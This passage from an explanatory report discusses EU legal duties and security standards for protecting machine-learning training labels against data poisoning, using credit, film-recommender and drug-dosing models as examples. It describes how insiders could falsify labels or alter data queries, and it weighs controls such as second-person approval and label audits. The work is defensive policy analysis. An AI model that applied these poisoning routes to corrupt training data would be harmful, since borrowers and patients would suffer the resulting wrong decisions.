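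EU law covers this only in part. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected, and lets them contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a human review. The right to correction clearly applies to the past borrower whose repaid loan is now recorded as a default. It applies less clearly to the new applicant whom the model refused as a result, because everything in the application may be accurate. The right to contest a decision helps only people who suspect something went wrong. Neither right clearly obliges a bank to reopen every affected decision on its own initiative.

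### Reporting to the authorities

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity and type, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Before informing the authorities, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which is another reason to work on copies.

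The reporting duty in Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's security duties for high-risk systems, so a provider should check when the reporting duty applies to its own system.

The definition depends on harm, whatever the cause, so it is unclear whether some poisoning cases meet it. A poisoned dosing model that seriously injures a patient does. If the hospital catches the false labels before any model is trained on them, no such harm occurs and there is nothing to report under Article 73, even if the tampering was deliberate. Wrongful refusals of credit to self-employed people in one town are harder to classify, because EU discrimination law mainly covers discrimination based on characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin and disability. Under the broader definition in the draft standard from CEN and CENELEC, any event that could compromise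 the integrity of an AI system or its assets is a cybersecurity incident, but that definition doesn't by itself create a duty to report.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the guidance explains when an incident counts as serious and how Article 73 fits with reporting duties under other EU laws. One of those laws is the GDPR, which treats a security breach that unlawfully alters personal data as a data breach. A bank may therefore have to notify its data protection authority of falsified loan records even if the AI Act requires no report.

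## How should security scale with the risk of the application?

Every defence against false labels has drawbacks. Second readings take up radiologists' time, holding labels back delays learning, and voting among separately trained models can make predictions worse for patients with rare conditions. A hospital needs to guard its dosing records carefully because lax security would endanger patients, but a streaming service would waste money by guarding its film ratings as carefully. An organisation can choose a level of security based on the harm a false label could do, the attacker it needs to withstand, or the loss it expects.

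### Levels based on harm

FIPS 199, a US government standard from 2004, rates information by the harm that losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The rating is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. For labels, the integrity rating matters most, because information loses integrity when somebody changes or destroys it without authorisation. A companion standard, FIPS 200, gives the whole system the highest of its ratings, and that rating determines which controls from NIST's general catalogue an agency starts with. The dose records behind a warfarin model would rate high for integrity even if the hospital had already published them in anonymous form.

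This method doesn't require estimating the chance of an attack. But it doesn't account for who might attack, so the hospital starts with the same controls whether it is worried about a resentful clerk or a foreign intelligence service.

Engineers who design safety equipment set a numerical target for reliability based on the harm a failure could cause. Under the international standard IEC 61508, they work out how far a device must reduce a risk and give it a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. An emergency valve at level 1 must work on at least 9 occasions in 10, and one at level 4 on at least 9,999 in 10,000. These numbers suit valves because worn parts fail at rates that engineers can measure. But an insider who tampers with a hospital's data chooses which labels to falsify. If the hospital's audit catches 99% of randomly chosen false labels, the insider will look for the kind it misses.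 The hospital can still require stricter protection where the harm would be greater, but it can't show that only one attack in 10,000 would succeed.

### Levels based on the attacker

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, defines security levels by the attacker's capabilities and motivation. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, specialist knowledge and moderate resources, and level 4 covers those with the same means and knowledge but extensive resources and strong motivation. The owner divides a plant into zones and sets a target level for each, so office printers can have a lower target than the reactor. A hospital could treat its label database and its reference set as separate zones, each with a higher target for integrity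 than for availability.

Insiders fit this scale badly. A clerk who records defaults as repaid loans has no budget and uses an ordinary form, which suggests level 2. But the clerk also knows the bank's ledger better than most professional hackers do.

RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for AI developers in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report concerns theft of a model's weights (its parameters).

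| Level | Attackers to withstand | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Days of work and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
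| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

The same list of attackers applies to poisoning, but many of the defences against weight theft don't. Model weights are a very large file, so a developer can slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves its network. That limit doesn't stop someone who flips 30 labels, because they change only 30 bits and take nothing out. A developer can also restrict access to the weights to a few people, but a hospital needs hundreds of doctors and nurses to record the results that become labels.

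### Control overlays for training data

NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI through overlays, which are versions of the catalogue tailored to one kind of system. It has renamed the project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems", but the project still covers training data, test data and model weights. It draws on the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues.

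NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) lists separate volumes for predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents and AI developers. NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The volume on using and fine-tuning predictive AI is the most relevant to credit and dosing models. US agencies already use FIPS 199 impact ratings to choose controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so overlays based on that catalogue could connect a model's potential for harm to specific protections for its labels. There still seems to be no accepted scale for ranking attackers who target training data, comparable to RAND's scale for those who target model weights.

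### Why expected loss is hard to use

The third approach compares the cost of a control with the losses it prevents:

expected annual loss = Σ (yearly probability of attack i) × (loss if attack i succeeds)

Suppose a bank thinks a poisoned credit model would cost it €2 million. If the chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is €200 a year, and a control costing €10,000 a year is a waste. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is €40,000 a year, and the same control may be worth paying for.

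The public record doesn't show which figure is closer, because nobody knows how many attacks stay hidden. Suppose 1,000 banks used credit models for a year without a publicly known attack. The 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly attack rate would be about 0.3% if every attack became known and 30% if only 1% did.

Attackers also respond to defences. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an engineer at the bank tries to poison the model. Editing the training table would work 50% of the time, and changing the query that produces the table would work 40% of the time. So the engineer would edit the table, and the expected annual loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × €2 million = €10,000.

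| Controls | Engineer's best route | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training table, 50% success | €10,000 |
| Signed table only | Query, 40% success | €8,000 |
| Reviewed queries only | Training table, 50% success | €10,000 |
| Both | Either, 5% success | €1,000 |

If the bank assumed the engineer would keep editing the table, it would estimate that the signatures save €9,000, when alone they save €2,000. Query review alone saves nothing. The value of each control depends on the others, so a bank that assesses them one at a time may reject both. The bank could also underestimate the savings, since a well-protected system may discourage the engineer from trying at all.

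Expected loss is also a poor guide because the bank counts only its own losses, while much of the harm falls on others. If false labels make it refuse 20 good borrowers, it loses the profit on 20 loans, but a refused family may lose the house it wanted to buy. A purely financial calculation would therefore give little weight to wrongful refusals, which are also the errors that monitoring is least able to detect.

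The bank can still use the formula backwards. Having a second person approve 2,000 label corrections takes about 170 hours a year, or €6,800 at €40 an hour. If approval would stop half of all attacks that cost €2 million, it pays for itself when such attacks have a yearly probability above

6,800 / (0.5 × 2,000,000) = 0.68%

or about one in 147 years. The bank then has to judge only whether the true probability is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating it.

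A reasonable way to combine the approaches is to base the minimum level of protection on the potential harm, then choose controls that can provide it against the likely attackers. Expected loss can help to choose among the controls that meet the minimum.

### What Article 15 requires

The EU AI Act bases its security requirements on potential harm but does not set numbered levels. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Security solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data.

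The word "appropriate" leaves much to the judgment of the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and puts its name to it. Nolte and colleagues explain that the provider must consider the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. It may leave acceptable risks in place, but must revisit that decision as the technology changes. They also argue that the provider should assess each component separately, including the training data. A model trained once on verified scans could then need fewer measures against poisoning than one retrained weekly on user reports.

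Article 15 seems stricter about accidents than about attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers expect more where the provider has more control, since a provider can prevent its own mistakes more easily than other people's attacks. This reasoning doesn't fit attacks by insiders well, because an employer chooses its staff and decides what they can edit.

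Two other requirements are relevant to targeted attacks. Nolte and colleagues read the Act's documentation rules as requiring accuracy figures both overall and for the specific groups the system will be used on. For systems that keep learning in use, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, as happens when a credit model refuses good borrowers.

### Does "unauthorised third parties" include an employee?

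Article 15 requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. On a narrow reading, this does not cover a bank clerk who falsifies loan records, because the clerk works for the bank and has permission to edit them.

The GDPR offers some support for this reading because its definition of a third party excludes people whom an organisation has authorised to handle personal data under its direct authority. The European Parliament and Council could have clarified the AI Act's wording when they amended it in 2026, but they left it unchanged, and the amending regulation itself refers to "attacks by third parties".

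On a broad reading, "unauthorised" describes the act. The bank authorised the clerk to correct labels, not to falsify them, and someone who secretly works against the bank no longer acts on its behalf. In its guidelines on the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board similarly treats an employee as a third party if they obtain data without authorisation and for purposes other than the employer's. That comparison fits an engineer who opens another department's files better than a clerk who edits assigned cases.

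The wording on data poisoning also supports the broad reading, because it covers attacks on the training data without specifying who carries them out. The narrow reading would have odd results. A bank's clerk is a third party when a software company provides a credit model that learns from the bank's ledger, but the provider's own employee when the bank builds the same model itself, even though the applicants suffer equally in both cases.

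The broad reading serves the Act's purpose better, but the narrow one is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. No court has had to choose between them, since the duty does not yet apply. Other duties cover part of the gap.

| Duty | How it helps against insiders | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Training and test data must be as free of errors as possible, and a false label is an error whoever entered it | Sets a standard for data, not for staff access |
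| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Requires technical and organisational measures against errors and faults | Nolte and colleagues read it as covering only unintentional causes |
| AI Act, Article 26(1) | Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must take measures to follow its instructions for use | Helps only if the instructions deal with label security |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Requires technical and organisational security, and staff may handle data only as instructed | Covers only personal data |
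| EU cybersecurity rules for banks (DORA) and for essential services such as hospitals (NIS2) | Require controls on staff access | Cover only certain sectors and organisations |

Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 mentions organisational measures for robustness but, unlike the GDPR and NIS2, only technical solutions for cybersecurity. This matters for insider threats because separation of duties and second-person approval are mainly organisational measures. It probably makes little practical difference to a bank, because the GDPR and DORA already restrict what its staff may do with customer records. A small software company that trains a model on anonymous data has fewer such duties, and would be wise to plan for insider threats whether or not Article 15 requires organisational measures for cybersecurity.

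### When the duties begin

The 2026 regulation postponed these requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as consumer credit scoring and recruitment. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, but the European Parliament's research service says lawmakers adopted it on 29 May. That date is probably a slip for 29 June, since a document from the Council of the EU (2026) shows that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

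If a provider lawfully puts a system into service before the relevant date, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear whether retraining a credit model on new labels counts as a design change. If it doesn't, a bank could keep retraining an old model on unprotected labels for years.

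A system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. This will rarely help in these examples, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, and a bank that builds a model for its own use is not selling a product. For regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15.

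### The draft standard prEN 18282

Providers can show that they meet Article 15 by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission has requested and accepted. CEN and CENELEC's draft *prEN 18282* (May 2026) is intended to be the one for cybersecurity. Its contents list and opening pages are free, and national standards bodies sell the full text.

The draft divides measures against data poisoning into the five kinds named in Article 15. It defines "detect" as identifying an attack or attempted attack, and "control" as limiting or managing its consequences over time. It also has sections on testing a system's resistance to poisoning and on acceptance criteria, and is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Providers who can't reasonably use a technique may choose another and justify the choice in their technical documentation.

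The draft is as ambiguous about insiders as the Act. Its definition of cybersecurity mentions "malicious third parties", but its definition of an attack covers any attempt to make unauthorised use of an asset, which could include a clerk's false correction. Its scope covers organisational as well as technical solutions, but a provider can comply without following the annex of recommended organisational controls. The draft doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the underlying computers.

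The draft is not yet a standard. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, the formal consultation began on 7 May 2026, and publication was planned for 12 January 2027. The German standards body DIN (2026) took comments until 15 July. In late October, Parliament's research service reported that only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development.

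Even once the standard is published, providers that follow it can rely on a presumption that they comply with the Act only after a reference to it appears in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act. Providers may also comply in other ways, but then they have to show that they comply.

The final text could be close to the draft. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards may skip the usual final vote after a successful consultation. If they do, comments are left for the next version, so a gap that commenters spotted in 2026, such as one on insiders, could remain in the first edition. Outsiders may also find it hard to follow how the text was developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*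 (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has raised the issue with the Commission.

### A film recommender, a credit model and a dosing model

The following example shows how an organisation could match security to risk. The ratings, from 1 (low) to 4 (high), are judgements and don't come from the AI Act or any standard.

| | Film recommender | Credit model | Drug-dosing model |
|---|---|---|---|
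| Harm from a wrong output | 1: a dull evening | 3: unaffordable debt or a wrongly refused loan | 4: bleeding, a clot or death |
| Difficulty of reversing it | 1: the viewer picks another film | 2: the bank can reconsider, though perhaps too late | 4: an injury may be permanent |
| Exposure of labels | 4: any customer can rate films | 2: clerks, engineers and data suppliers | 2: doctors, laboratory staff and engineers |
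| Delay of outcomes | 1: minutes or days | 4: a year or more, or never after a refusal | 2: days to weeks |

Harm and reversibility should set the minimum level of security, because exposed labels matter little if false ones can't hurt anybody. Exposure then shows where to put the controls, and delay shows how much the organisation must check before it releases a model. Adding up the ratings would be a mistake. The totals are 7, 11 and 12, which makes the credit model seem to need almost the same security as the dosing model. A film service that waited a year for ratings would score 10, although its worst mistake would be to recommend a film that someone didn't enjoy.

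Counting the people affected can mislead in the same way. Poisoned ratings might affect a million viewers in a day. The bank in the earlier credit example made about 320 loans before defaults revealed the false labels. A hospital that starts 30 patients a week on a drug and takes three weeks to notice bad doses would expose only 90 people, but its dosing model needs the most protection of the three systems.

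| | Film recommender | Credit model | Drug-dosing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers to withstand | People with fake accounts | A dishonest clerk or engineer | The same kinds of insider, or an intruder using an engineer's account |
| Controls on labels | Less weight for ratings from new accounts | A log of edits, with approval by a second person | The same, plus checks against prescriptions and blood tests |
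| Checks before training | An automatic filter for floods of ratings | A label audit, with people reviewing the flagged records | The same, plus verification of the highest-leverage doses |
| Checks before release | A comparison with last week's model | A comparison with the old model, group by group, and a reference set that auditors hold | The same, plus a trial of the median of separately trained models |
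| Checks in use | Complaints and viewing figures | Early arrears, and a few random approvals just below the cutoff | Fixed dose limits, a pharmacist's approval and blood tests |
| Fallback | A list of popular films | Loan officers | Standard dosing tables |

The measures in the strictest column needn't take much work. If a hospital has 5,700 patient records, about as many as the public warfarin data, checking the 5% with the highest leverage means looking up 285 prescriptions. At ten minutes each, that takes about 48 hours.

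Risk ratings depend on how people use a model, so a small change in use can raise or lower the rating. A film recommender for children could do more harm than one for adults if false labels led it to suggest violent films. A dosing model that controls an infusion pump directly needs stricter protection than one that advises a pharmacist, because nobody reviews the dose before the patient receives it.

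### Dangerous uses outside the legal categories

A legal list of high-risk uses can miss dangerous systems. EU law does not require outside assessment for many devices that hospitals build for their own patients. A dosing model built in-house may therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, even though it could injure patients in the same way as a commercial one. The category can also include only one of two models that share data, such as a bank's lending and monitoring models.

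A list still has advantages, because providers can look up their duties in advance and authorities don't have to argue over each dataset. It makes sense to treat the legal category as a minimum and to classify data as well as systems. Under the FIPS approach, a table would take the highest rating of any model that learns from it. The bank would then protect its table of defaults to the standard of the lending model, whichever team had created the table. But if an organisation keeps all its data in one place, this approach can make all of it high-risk, so it helps to separate harmless data from labels that affect people's lives.

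### Levels and box-ticking

Fixed levels also encourage organisations to satisfy the checklist instead of stopping attacks. In the studies of double-checking, nurses completed most of the required checks but seldom made them independently. A bank could likewise document second-person approval for every label change while the approvers accept changes without reviewing them. A provider whose system is near the boundary between two categories may also describe the system's purpose so that it falls in the lower one.

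Tests of results are harder to fake than descriptions of procedures. An auditor could plant 30 false labels in a copy of the bank's data and count how many the staff and software find before a model trains on them. The auditor could also test approvers by submitting false corrections without warning and withdrawing them before they reach the real training data. Even catching all 30 labels would be limited evidence, because a system that misses 9% of false labels has about a 6% chance of doing so. The auditor should also choose labels as an attacker would, concentrating on one group or on records near the cutoff, and change the method each time.

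A checklist is still better than nothing for an organisation that has never considered who can edit its labels. The bigger danger is that the organisation does nothing beyond the checklist, because attackers will try methods it doesn't cover.

### The burden on small providers

Security costs more per decision in a small organisation, since much of the work doesn't shrink with the number of customers. If protecting labels costs €30,000 a year, a lender with 100,000 applications a year pays €0.30 per application, while one with 1,000 pays €30. High costs could also push small providers out of the market. In healthcare, hospitals would then depend on fewer suppliers, so poisoned data at one supplier would affect more patients.

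The 2026 regulation lets smaller companies simplify their technical documentation and scale their quality-management system to their size. It also extends some of this relief to companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of small and medium-sized. For them, the maximum fine is now the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. However, the regulation still requires the same rigour and protection from every company. This is fair to patients, because a wrong dose harms them equally whatever the company's size, but it means that most of the relief concerns paperwork, and a small company still needs as long as a large one to check a prescription.

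Small providers can reduce the cost by sharing the work, for example by paying one outside auditor to hold reference sets for several clinics. They can also reduce the security they need by limiting what the model can do. If software prevents a dosing model from moving more than 10% away from the standard table, false labels can do much less harm, but patients whose needs differ most from the table would gain the least from the model.
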